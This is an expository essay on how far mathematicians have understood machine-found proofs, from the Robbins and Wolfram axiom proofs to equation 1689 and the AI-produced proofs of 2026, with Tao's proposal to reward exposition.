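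Rewriting a proof to make it easier to read can introduce mistakes, but Mizar and Isabelle checked that the readable versions were still correct. In the Isabelle version, though, a built-in prover called metis justifies many of the lines. It takes a list of earlier facts and finds the substitutions itself, so the text has a clear plan but still has some of the gaps that Fitelson had filled.

### Programs that simplify proofs

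Shortening a proof and introducing abbreviations are both partly mechanical, and researchers have automated some of this work. In *Proof simplification and automated theorem proving* (2019), Michael Kinyon notes that the first proof a prover finds is usually far from the simplest, and uses that proof to guide further searches for a simpler one. This produces simpler proofs, but Kinyon leaves open what "simple" ought to mean. The proof with the fewest steps, the one with the shortest formulas and the one with the clearest plan can all be different, as Veroff's derivation illustrates.

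Jiří Vyskočil, David Stanovský and Josef Urban took up abbreviations in *Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions* (2010). Their algorithm looks for patterns that recur in a proof and introduces definitions for them where this makes the whole text shorter. They implemented it and tested it on proofs that automated provers had found. One of the lemmas in Wampler-Doty's Isabelle version, with its letters changed, shows what such a program has to work with:

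n(n(n(n(n(a) + b) + a + 2b) + n(n(a) + b) + c) + n(b + c)) = c

The expression n(n(a) + b) occurs twice. Calling it d gives

n(n(n(d + a + 2b) + d + c) + n(b + c)) = c

A compression program could easily find this definition, Dahn's δ, but it would choose it for its length. The program's output wouldn't explain that d means "a but not b", the reading that makes Robbins's equation obvious.

### How much understanding came back?

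People can now follow the proof. A patient reader who knows school algebra can check Dahn's half in an afternoon, and Mann's version covers the rest.

They can also explain a good part of it. Robbins's equation is a statement about removing one thing from another, and it makes a candidate zero behave more and more like a real one. Once there is a real zero, a few lines are enough to prove that the algebra is Boolean. This is more insight than the Encyclopedia of Mathematics recognized when it reported "little insight" as of 2000, two years after Dahn's article. But its verdict is still partly right, because the three steps that use W are valid, yet nothing suggests W beforehand except that it works. Complex numbers explain the similar role of 2abcd in the two-squares proof, but nobody seems to have found an equivalent explanation for W.

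*A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) gives a reason to expect this. It treats the Robbins proof as a combinatorial object, a sequence of statements in a vast space, and argues that human methods reach only a tiny fraction of that space. Dahn's revision suggests that the boundary is less sharp. Although the proof came from outside that fraction, most of it turned out to have a plan small enough for a person to grasp, with one difficult step left over.

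A reader who remembers the ladder, the comparison of A with B, and W could plausibly reproduce the proof without the text. None of these writers appears to have tested this.

The hardest test is applying the proof's ideas to a new case, and no later theorem appears to use them. A partial list of works citing McCune's 1997 article consists mostly of research on automated reasoning. One entry concerns axioms for XPath, a language for selecting parts of documents. This would fit Argonne's remark that the theorem has a few uses in the study of axiom systems, though such a use would require the theorem but not its proof. Other people could reuse EQP's search methods, which Hurd's 2004 Oxford lecture on the conjecture explains over fifteen slides without showing a line of the proof.

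The proof may be hard to understand partly because of the theorem itself. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* notes that the only known examples of Robbins algebras were Boolean, which gave mathematicians little to build intuitions on. The proof showed that there are no others. In a Boolean algebra, x₀ is zero, A and B both equal x, and the equation n(A) = n(B) is trivial. So the lemmas describe a situation that never occurs, and readers have no non-Boolean Robbins algebra to try them on.

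## Why do some machine proofs stay unexplained?

Within two years of EQP's success, readers had found a plan behind most of the Robbins proof. Nobody has found one for the Wolfram axiom proof of 2000, which also concerns Boolean algebra and came from an equational prover.

### The Wolfram axiom

The axiom uses a single operation, NAND. Here a · b means "not both a and b", and this is enough to express every other operation. "Not a", for example, is a · a. The axiom is

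((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c

It defines Boolean algebra by itself, with no help from commutativity or any other rule.

It is easy to see that the equation is true in a Boolean algebra. The second half, a · ((a · c) · a), simplifies to a · c. The equation then means that every member of c is in a or isn't in both a and b. For example, every member of a club owns a car or doesn't own both a car and a bicycle.

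As with Robbins's equation, the other direction is the hard one. With plain a · c in the second half, the equation has only four NANDs and is too weak, because a single equation needs at least six. So the extra NANDs matter, but it is hard to say why. Replacing the inner a · c with c · a gives another true equation, but McCune, Veroff and colleagues (2002), in *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra*, could not determine whether it is also an axiom.

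Stephen Wolfram, the physicist behind the program Mathematica, found the axiom by exhaustive search. Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018), describes going through 288,684 equations with six NANDs on January 29, 2000. Only 25 passed the tests for being strong enough. Waldmeister, an equational prover, then showed that two of them really are axioms: the one above and a sister axiom,

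(a · ((c · a) · a)) · (c · (b · a)) = c

Wolfram shares the credit with the group around Argonne. He sent them the 25 candidates and asked whether Otter could prove any of them. In June 2000 Veroff and McCune published a proof for the sister axiom in *A Short Sheffer axiom for Boolean algebra*. That axiom has 15 symbols, while the shortest single axiom they had known before had 105. The 2002 article, whose six authors include Fitelson and Wos, added the Wolfram axiom in mirror image, with the two sides of every NAND swapped. In *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*, Burris (2025) opened an online discussion of who came first. Bruno Le Floch, a string theorist, concluded there that Wolfram had probably found both axioms earlier, but the Argonne group had published first and in a form others could reproduce.

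Wolfram also writes in his essay that only two of the 25 candidates survived, which appears to be wrong. According to a 2003 note on the article's companion web page (McCune, Veroff and colleagues, 2000), Thomas Hillenbrand had proved two more with Waldmeister. The Wolfram axiom is therefore one of at least four equally short ones, not counting mirror images.

### What the proof looks like

Wolfram printed the proof in a 2002 book, using 4-point type to fit it on two pages. His *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, from January 2025, presents a newer version that has 307 steps and fills about 30 pages. It derives the three axioms that Henry Sheffer published for NAND in 1913. Its intermediate equations, or lemmas, have up to 60 symbols.

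Much of the proof establishes one short lemma, a · b = b · a, which takes 104 steps. Veroff had shown that commutativity together with any of the 25 candidates is enough for Boolean algebra. So the main thing to explain is why this candidate, which is so asymmetric between left and right, implies commutativity.

As in EQP's proof, each step substitutes one equation into another. In 47 of the 101 lemmas leading to commutativity, the prover only had to choose values for the variables in one of the two equations. In the other 54 it had to choose values in both, which is harder for a reader to reconstruct. The first step is of this kind, and Wolfram calls it pretty difficult to follow.

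Few of the lemmas are familiar. The lemma a · a = a · ((a · a) · a) is easy to read. In a Boolean algebra (a · a) · a is always true, so both sides mean "not a". But of the lemmas that the rest of the proof relies on most, Wolfram recognized only commutativity.

Wolfram tried several ways to make the proof easier:

- Removing the lemmas and using only the axiom itself turns 104 steps into 83,314, and the largest expression along the way has a size of 63,245.
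- Naming the most common subexpressions barely shortens the proof.
- In proofs of 1,341 other facts about NAND, 49 lemmas appear every time. Assuming all of them from the start cuts the proof of commutativity to 51 lemmas, but it is no easier to understand.
- Language models either produced wrong proofs or wrote general essays about the right one. These were models from before 2025, so the result says little about current ones.

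Wolfram concluded that in a quarter of a century nobody had "made much headway" in understanding the proof, and challenged readers to find a version that a person could follow and reproduce, preferably with an "aha!" somewhere. Wolfram had considered offering a prize in 2018 but couldn't see how to judge the entries objectively.

Nobody seems to have met the challenge. The closest attempt is a formal proof for the sister axiom, in the Lean community's *Minimal Sheffer stroke axioms for Boolean algebra*. It condenses Otter's derivation to ten lemmas before commutativity. The lemmas have names such as eq74 and eq75, after the line numbers in Otter's proof, which suggests that nobody had found more descriptive names for them.

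### Do some truths have no short explanation?

Wolfram suspects that there is nothing to find, and that the theorem "just happens to be true". Part of the argument is that almost no theorems have short proofs. With an alphabet of k symbols, there are fewer than kⁿ⁺¹ strings of n symbols or fewer. Each proof establishes one theorem, its last line, so fewer than kⁿ⁺¹ theorems have a proof of at most n symbols. There are infinitely many theorems, so all but finitely many need a longer proof, however large n is.

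This is correct but much weaker than it sounds. A proof contains the theorem it proves, so a theorem with a million symbols needs a proof with at least a million, even if the theorem is as obvious as "x = x" with a huge expression in place of x. The count therefore doesn't show that any short theorem, such as the seven-symbol a · b = b · a, has a long proof.

A second argument does cover short theorems. Suppose a formula, however fast-growing, gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any theorem with n symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for ordinary logic. Nor can any program decide in general whether a list of equations about one operation implies another equation. So no such formula exists, and some short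 theorems have only extremely long proofs.

But neither argument shows that a particular theorem is one of the bad cases. The known proof for the Wolfram axiom has 307 steps, and nobody has ruled out a proof with thirty. There are signs that the known proof is longer than necessary. Wolfram generated thousands of lemmas that are two substitutions away from the axiom, and the prover most often took four steps to prove one. McCune and colleagues shortened the sister axiom's proof to 66 steps, with commutativity on the twentieth line, by repeatedly blocking some equations and searching again. They suspected that even shorter proofs exist.

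The length of a proof also depends on what it may use. The arguments above assume fixed axioms and rules, but mathematicians often explain a result by introducing a new concept, as they do when they use complex numbers to explain sums of two squares. Wolfram accepts this and mentions complex numbers in connection with cubic equations. A new concept might make the 104 steps unnecessary, and counting proofs in the old language could not rule that out.

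A short proof is not necessarily an explanation either. Wolfram reduced the 56-step proof of another NAND theorem to nine steps by adding commutativity and one more lemma as assumptions, but still found those steps "remarkably hard to follow".

So the pessimistic view is a guess about this theorem, supported mainly by failed attempts to explain it. The guess is reasonable because the axiom came from a search through hundreds of thousands of equations, and nobody chose it for its meaning. But Wolfram made most of the attempts himself, many of them statistical measurements of the proof, and few people seem to have worked on the algebra.

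### A case where someone found an explanation

The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, has a good example of the opposite outcome. Its contributors took all 4,694 equations that use one operation at most four times, and worked out which ones imply which others. That is about 22 million questions. Equation 1689, with the operation written as plain multiplication, is

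(yx)((xz)z) = x

Equation 1689 implies equation 2, x = y, which means the whole set has only one element. A draft of the project's paper said that all known proofs of this were computer-assisted. In May 2025, Le Floch objected in *Alternative proofs of E1689⊢E2* that this claim was too strong, and posted a readable proof. Some of its lemmas started as ideas from Prover9, the successor to Otter.

Le Floch gives the expression (xz)z its own symbol. We can call it a key for x, with one for each z. Equation 1689 then means that multiplying any product yx by any key for x gives x back.

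The plan is to show that every element is a key for itself. Once this is known, (yx)x = x for all x and y. With the letters changed, this is (xz)z = z, so every element z is a key for every x. Equation 1689 becomes

(yx)z = x

Now take any elements a, b, c and d. By this rule a = (da)c, so ab = ((da)c)b, which equals c by the same rule. Since c was arbitrary, ab equals every element, so there can be only one element.

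It remains to show that an arbitrary element a is a key for itself. Let k be a key for a, and let m be a key for k.

1. am = k. For any w, (wa)k = a, because k is a key for a. Since m is a key for k, ((wa)k)m = k, and the left side is am.
2. km is a key for a, because step 1 gives km = (am)m.
3. (ab)b = a(bz) for any b and any key z for b. Multiplying (ab)b by z gives b, so bz is a key for (ab)b. Since (ab)b is itself a key for a, step 1 gives the equation.
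4. Let n = km and e = an. Step 3 with k for b and m for z gives (ak)k = a(km) = e, so e is a key for a. Step 3 with a for b and n for z gives (aa)a = a(an) = ae. Because e is a key for a, ((aa)a)e = a. So (ae)e = a, and a is a key for itself.

A reader can follow this and explain why it works, and could probably rebuild it from the idea of a key. Step 4 still uses a trick, but a much smaller one than W in the Robbins proof.

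The project's existing proof was essentially a translation of a prover's output, "with zero insight" in Le Floch's words, and Le Floch planned to delete it rather than humanize it. People came to understand the theorem through a new proof, and the old one stayed opaque. The same could happen with the Wolfram axiom.

Someone can work through a readable proof without understanding it. Tao, a leading mathematician, translated Le Floch's clearly written proof into Lean so that a program could check it. He went line by line and finished in 48 minutes, with automated tools filling in about half of the steps. He reported working "without any conception of the big picture".

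### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is a different kind of case, because mathematicians have always understood the plan of its proof.

Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries has three neighbours or fewer, merging that country into a neighbour gives a smaller map, which needs only four colours. When we put the country back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free and the original map didn't need five. A smallest counterexample therefore can't contain such a country. In 1879 Alfred Kempe showed that it can't contain one with four neighbours either, by swapping colours along chains of countries. Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer, so only the case of five was left. Kempe's argument for that case contained an error, which Percy Heawood found in 1890.

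Appel and Haken proved the four color theorem by using clusters of countries instead of single ones. They listed well over a thousand clusters and proved that every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. They also proved that none of these clusters can appear in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists. A computer did this second part, cluster by cluster. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas shortened the list to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof.

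A mathematician can explain why checking the list is enough and what the computer does with each cluster. Graph theorists also use the same methods on many other colouring problems. But nobody can reproduce the proof without a computer, and nobody knows why all 633 clusters pass, beyond the fact that each one does. Thurston reported this complaint, which is much milder than the one about the Wolfram axiom, whose proof has no plan from which a reader could learn what the individual steps are for.

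### What seems to predict recovery?

Length is probably part of the reason. EQP's proof had fifteen lines, and the Wolfram proof has 307 steps. But length depends on the prover and on how it counts steps, and shortening a proof doesn't explain it. In the Equational Theories Project, the prover Vampire needed 62 steps to derive equation 448 from equation 650, and Tao challenged people to find any other proof. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) presents a tool that combines the output of two provers and shortens the proof to 20 steps. The result is easier to read, but the tool doesn't give reasons for the steps. When someone produced a version in which one Lean command justified nearly every line, Tao asked whether it counted as human-readable. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had already suggested that the real challenge was to find a proof humans could understand.

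Long lemmas are also an obstacle, but sometimes a removable one. Dahn's δ, which meant "x but not y", shortened the equations in the Robbins proof. Wolfram could also name the common pieces, but the names had no such meaning. A link to a familiar concept therefore looks like the best of the three predictors, but it is hard to use in advance. The Robbins proof appeared to have no such link before Dahn's work, and nobody can be sure that a proof lacks one until someone has looked hard for it.

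A machine proof is also more likely to be explained if people care about the problem. Robbins's problem had been famous among logicians for decades, and several people began studying its machine proof straight away. Equation 1689 belonged to a project whose members were already discussing one another's proofs. The Wolfram axiom answered a question about how short an axiom could be, and once it was answered, few people had a reason to study the proof.

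The evidence for all of this is thin, consisting of a handful of proofs that someone found interesting enough to write about. The features also tend to occur together. For example, a short proof with a recognizable idea also attracts more readers. A better test would be to draw machine proofs at random, give each to several mathematicians for the same amount of time, and record which ones they could explain. The Equational Theories Project has plenty of suitable proofs, but nobody appears to have tried this.

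## What happened when mathematicians set out to understand the AI proofs of 2026?

Few people studied the proof of the Wolfram axiom. But when AI systems began in 2026 to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, experts started reading the proofs within days. In May an AI system disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mathematicians checked it, presented it to others and digested it, which is Terence Tao's word for explaining, refereeing and absorbing a proof after someone has found it. The bigger results that autumn were harder to absorb.

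| Result | Size | How people checked it | Who explained it, and how fast | What readers had learned by December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October 6 | 199 pages | Lean, and reading by experts | Number theorists, in about two weeks | How the proof combines several known tools |
| The rest of OpenAI's October release | About 720 manuscripts | Lean for some, nothing independent for most | Volunteers, still at work | A few reusable ideas |
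| Riemann hypothesis, November 20 | 17 million lines of Lean | Several proof checkers, within a day | Several mathematicians with AI help, an outline within days | The plan, without its hardest estimate |
| Invariant subspace problem, December 2 | 5 pages | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers | Too recent to say | The answer |

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

For complex numbers s with real part above 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and there is one natural way to extend it to other values of s. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) defines the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as the weaker claim that, for some fixed number θ below 1, no zero has real part above θ. Mathematicians had long known that a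 region next to the line with real part 1 has no zeros, but that region keeps getting thinner higher up, so it didn't give a fixed θ.

The zeros determine how much the number of primes up to x can differ from its expected value. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the difference is at most x to the power θ. There are about 10³⁸ primes up to 10⁴⁰, and the difference is at most about 10³⁵ if θ = 7/8, or 10²⁰ if θ = 1/2.

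OpenAI's internal model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis with θ = 7/8 in a manuscript dated September 30, and with the weaker value 11/12 in a companion dated October 5. OpenAI published both on October 6. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł, who called the implications "staggering" because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

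### The central idea

The proof is about the Möbius function μ(n). This is 0 if some prime divides n twice. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The function matters because

μ(1)/1ˢ + μ(2)/2ˢ + μ(3)/3ˢ + … = 1/ζ(s)

If the sum μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(x) grows no faster than x^θ, then the series above converges whenever the real part of s is greater than θ. So 1/ζ(s) is finite there, and ζ(s) can't be zero. The values of μ look like coin flips, which suggests that their sum is usually around √x. But before 2026 nobody could prove a bound with any fixed θ below 1.

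Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, condenses the proof's way around this into one dense sentence. It has four steps:

1. Twist the sum. Multiply each μ(n) by the sextic residue symbol of a and n, which is one of the six sixth roots of 1, or 0 if a and n share a factor. When n is prime, the symbol is 1 exactly when a leaves the same remainder as a sixth power. The proof uses these symbols for all a at once. The original sum is still in this family, because the symbol is 1 for every suitable n if a is itself a sixth power.
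2. Sum over a first. A standard method called Poisson summation replaces a sum by a sum of its frequencies. This turns the sextic symbols into sextic Gauss sums, which add up the values of a symbol multiplied by evenly spaced points on a circle.
3. Remove μ. The product of μ(n) and a sextic Gauss sum is a cubic Gauss sum times simple factors, and μ no longer appears.
4. Use the symmetry of cubic Gauss sums. Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson had shown that these sums are the coefficients of a highly symmetric function. The symmetry turns the sextic family into a quadratic one, whose symbols are just 1, −1 and 0. For that family, mathematicians already had very good bounds on average.

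The whole argument uses numbers of the form u + vω, where ω is a cube root of 1, because this system contains all six sixth roots of 1. The system has its own zeta function. Every zero of ζ with real part between 0 and 1 is also a zero of that function, so it is enough to exclude zeros of that function.

Classical facts about Gauss sums explain the third step. Take a prime p in this system, and let N be its norm, which measures its size. Write g₂, g₃ and g₆ for its quadratic, cubic and sextic Gauss sums. Then, up to a root of 1,

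g₆ = g₂ · g₃² / N

We also have g₃³ = −N · p. For example, 7 factors as (1 + 3ω)(1 + 3ω²), and the cube of a cubic Gauss sum for 7 is −7(1 + 3ω). Since g₃ times its complex conjugate is N, dividing by g₃ gives g₃² as −p times the conjugate of g₃. So g₆ is the conjugate of g₃ times simple factors, with a minus sign. If n is a product of different primes, each prime contributes one minus sign, and the product of these signs is μ(n). Multiplying by μ(n) removes them, because μ(n)² = 1.

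Someone who knows these facts can see why the proof uses sixth powers, since a sextic Gauss sum contains a hidden copy of μ. The W in the Robbins proof still lacks this kind of explanation.

### Who unpacked the proof?

Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech had developed some of the proof's techniques for a different problem about cubic Gauss sums. They and other number theorists studied the manuscripts, and by October 19, thirteen days after the release, Quanta Magazine had reported that human experts had unpacked the proof. It did not need the new concepts mathematicians had expected, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

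It probably helped a great deal that Dunn and Radziwiłł already knew the concepts and had invented some of the tools. Their task was to see how the proof combined them, whereas the readers of EQP's proof had to invent the notion of "x but not y" before its equations made sense.

Mathematicians had not finished understanding the proofs. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, from October 23, Dunn says he believes the 11/12 manuscript is correct, but that he and others are still trying to understand what makes the arguments work and how far the method can go. Xie's summary is not purely a human achievement, since an AI system read each proof first in that survey.

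### What people did with it

Other mathematicians quickly built on the proof. Within a week of the release, Liu lowered the bound below 7/8 in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and checked the results in Lean. Sang followed a few days later with *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On October 12, Thorner extended the statement to every number field (the fractions extended by roots of some polynomial) in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026), though only with θ = 1 − 1/6000. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written at the end of the month, cites follow-up work by at least five people.

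These results apply the idea to new cases, which is the hardest test of understanding, but they vary in how much understanding they require. Liu kept OpenAI's exact arithmetic formulas and mostly changed the parameters, which one can do without deeply understanding where the formulas come from. Thorner's theorem is much broader, but a program called AxiomProver generated the proofs and verified them in Lean.

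The best evidence is a November paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026). It moves the argument to numbers of the form u + vi, where i is the square root of −1, and uses fourth powers instead of sixth powers. The author wanted a shorter, more readable proof and accepted a much weaker θ of 599/600 to get it. According to the paper's AI statement, the author provided the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it. Seeing that fourth powers might also work requires some understanding of why sixth powers do. But the author had AI help turning the idea into a proof, so this is a weaker test of understanding than it would have been ten years ago.

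Mathematicians can also use the theorem without understanding any of its proof. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) takes the 7/8 result as a hypothesis and states that neither the proof nor its formalization has been examined. Λ measures, in a sense, how close the Riemann hypothesis is to failing. The hypothesis is true exactly when Λ is 0, so the November proof made the new bound obsolete within weeks.

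The same proof replaced the quasi-Riemann hypothesis itself for the zeta function and its close relatives, the Dirichlet L-functions, but it did not cover the zeta functions of all number fields. In *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, Cook (2026) describes these as the next step, where people are again making progress by extending the region without zeros. So the method may turn out to be more useful than the theorem OpenAI announced.

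### The rest of the October release

The quasi-Riemann manuscripts were two of the 722 in the release. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, one for each problem. The release includes claimed solutions to some of the best-known open problems in algebra, geometry and computer science.

*Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the manuscripts unreadable and reports that by mid-October OpenAI had withdrawn at least three and corrected twelve. About 42% came with a claim of formalization in Lean. Even for these, someone has to compare the formal statements with the English ones.

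In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that people who prove a theorem owe the field an explanation of what they did, including which steps are new and which are well known. Huiberts says OpenAI neglected this duty, failed to credit earlier ideas and spread its results over far too many files. These complaints would apply even if every proof were correct. A journal would ask a human author to revise such a paper, and the ideas would not enter the literature until the author did.

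Volunteers took over some of this work. In late October, *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited everyone from students to professors to help improve the write-ups and their citations.

Xie tried a faster method on 38 of the 372 families. For each one, an AI system read the proof, picked out up to three devices that looked new, and compared them with earlier work. One manuscript showed that a certain problem needs very large logic circuits if they are only three layers deep. Xie used a lemma from that manuscript to prove a similar result for any fixed number of layers. Xie thus applied an idea from a machine proof, but did not compile any of the Lean files or certify the proofs in the survey.

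The survey also found that many of the manuscripts, like the quasi-Riemann proof, apply an established method in an area where nobody had tried it. For example, one uses a 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points to settle a question about an infinite group, and another uses a 2009 theorem about circuits to study prime factors. Xie found no new theory comparable to the great theories of twentieth-century geometry.

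This gives some reason for optimism. EQP and Waldmeister built proofs only from equations, so their lemmas often had no human meaning. The AI systems of 2026 learned from human mathematics and mostly use its concepts, so a specialist can start from familiar ideas. Their proofs can also contain new ideas. When Claude proved a result about the zeros of the zeta function in August, the Oxford number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

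### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 without a paper. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics the proof relies on, and thought a written version would be enormous and unreadable. The proof is 17 million lines long. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

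The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the library, and all got the same exported proof file. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics. Two independent tools then verified that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement. The proof checkers ran on the exported file, so malicious code hidden in the original source could not have interfered with them. Sutherland confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

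So within a day the theorem was about as certain as any in mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who helped popularize Lean among mathematicians, said that nobody yet knew why it was true.

An outline came almost as fast. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), sorts the library into 14 components and describes the argument in three steps. The argument starts with a weighted count of the primes and prime powers up to y, minus its expected value. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this difference, after subtracting a small constant and dividing by √y, stays within about 0.046 of zero. A zero with real part β greater than 1/2 would add a wave whose height grows like y^β.

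1. Arithmetic shows that certain combinations of such differences don't rise much above √y. It shows this on long stretches, from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y.
2. Analysis turns this into a statement about zeros. A wave goes up as well as down, so a ceiling on the difference is enough to exclude the wave, and therefore any zero with real part above 1/2.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

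The second and third steps are close to standard number theory, and proof checkers have confirmed them separately, assuming the first step. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √y theta lifts, operations that carry a symmetric function from one setting to another. These chains are strange because they get longer as y grows, and it is much harder to explain why they give the right bound.

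Readers have worked on this step in several ways. Rubinstein wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a guide, with three AI systems, posting a 164-page version on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and estimates that it proves from known theorems. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so it does not prove the inequality. It also works through the simplest case in full.

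On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and Rubinstein reports that all six proof checkers accepted it the following day. Another edition, meant for reading, is four times as long. The speed of this reduction suggests that very little of the original length was needed to express the proof's idea.

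On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) combined the original proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide into a short derivation. It samples the prime sum only at fourth powers and restates the remaining estimate more simply, but doesn't derive it either.

The explanations by Naskręcki, Rubinstein and Holtz therefore all stop at roughly the same place, which shows readers where the unexplained part is. The situation resembles that of the Robbins proof when people knew that a pair satisfying Winker's condition was enough but could not explain why such a pair exists.

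Many mathematicians want to understand the proof. On December 1 the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on it in Cambridge, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre. A talk can quickly spread an outline of the proof, which is much more than people had on November 20. It will take longer to find out whether anyone can reproduce the first step.

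Some of the other maps are cruder. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive chart that labels each of the 175,187 files in the original library with an area of mathematics. An automatic classifier produced the labels, and a language model given the same files assigned the same label only about half the time.

### Short counterexamples

An AI proof can be short. The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. A Hilbert space here is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, a bounded linear operator is a kind of transformation of it, and a closed subspace is one that contains its limits. In a finite-dimensional complex space of dimension two or more, the answer is yes, because every matrix has an eigenvector, and the line through it is such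 a subspace.

On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with an operator that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed proof checkers. Any specialist can read a paper that short, but three days were too few to find out whether they also learn from it how one might have thought of this operator.

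The Jacobian conjecture, which an AI model refuted earlier in the year, shows the difference. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. One can check a counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. This calculation gives no hint of where the map came from.

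Tao published a digestion of the counterexample on his blog. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) points out that, by Tao's own account, much of the post reports what an AI system told him. If so, the post is a less clear example of human digestion than it first appears, though Tao still had to choose the questions and judge the answers.

### Tao's proposal

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, argues that the profession rewards the wrong part of the work. Tao divides problem solving into five stages:

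1. finding a proof
2. verifying it
3. writing it up so that others can follow
4. having the community digest and accept it
5. working it into the standard theory of the subject

In the last stage, mathematicians state the result in its natural generality and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof." Le Floch did something like this for equation 1689, where the first proof was a translation of a prover's output. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable, and notes that AI systems themselves learned from the theories it produced.

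Rewarding only the discovery of proofs did little harm for a long time, because whoever found a proof usually also explained it and trained others to use it. AI separates these activities by speeding up the finding and verifying of proofs far more than the later stages, and Tao predicts "proof indigestion" as unread proofs pile up. According to Shepherd's *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to reach a solution in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and formalizing and verifying it in Lean took only 17 more.

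Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and the search for the right proof. As a rule of thumb, he says authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attribution. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it.

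Better writing by AI systems would only partly solve the problem. Tao complains that these systems often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones, but he also worries about proofs that read too smoothly. When people struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show the reader where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers.

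*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* doubts that the proposal will work, because checking a flood of AI papers doesn't sound prestigious and machines can take over refereeing too. This is a good objection to rewarding verification, which proof checkers already do better than people, but a weaker objection to rewarding explanation. Dunn and Radziwiłł did receive public attention in October, but partly because the proof used their earlier work, so it isn't clear that someone who had only explained the proof would have received as much.

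Some authors already work the way Tao recommends, on a small scale. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) presents AI-guided proofs about Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. People chose the problems, then verified, repaired and explained the model's proofs. The paper treats a generated proof as the beginning of the mathematical work, because readers still have to learn why the statement is natural, which ideas make the proof work and what new questions it raises.

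### The shortage of human attention

Mathematicians probably cannot give every proof this much care. Experts needed about two weeks for a first account of the quasi-Riemann proof. At that speed, one team would need more than fourteen years for the 372 families in OpenAI's release. Many teams can work at once, but each proof needs readers who know its area. Dunn and Radziwiłł, for example, could not have done the same for a proof about infinite groups. There may be only a handful of suitable readers for each proof.

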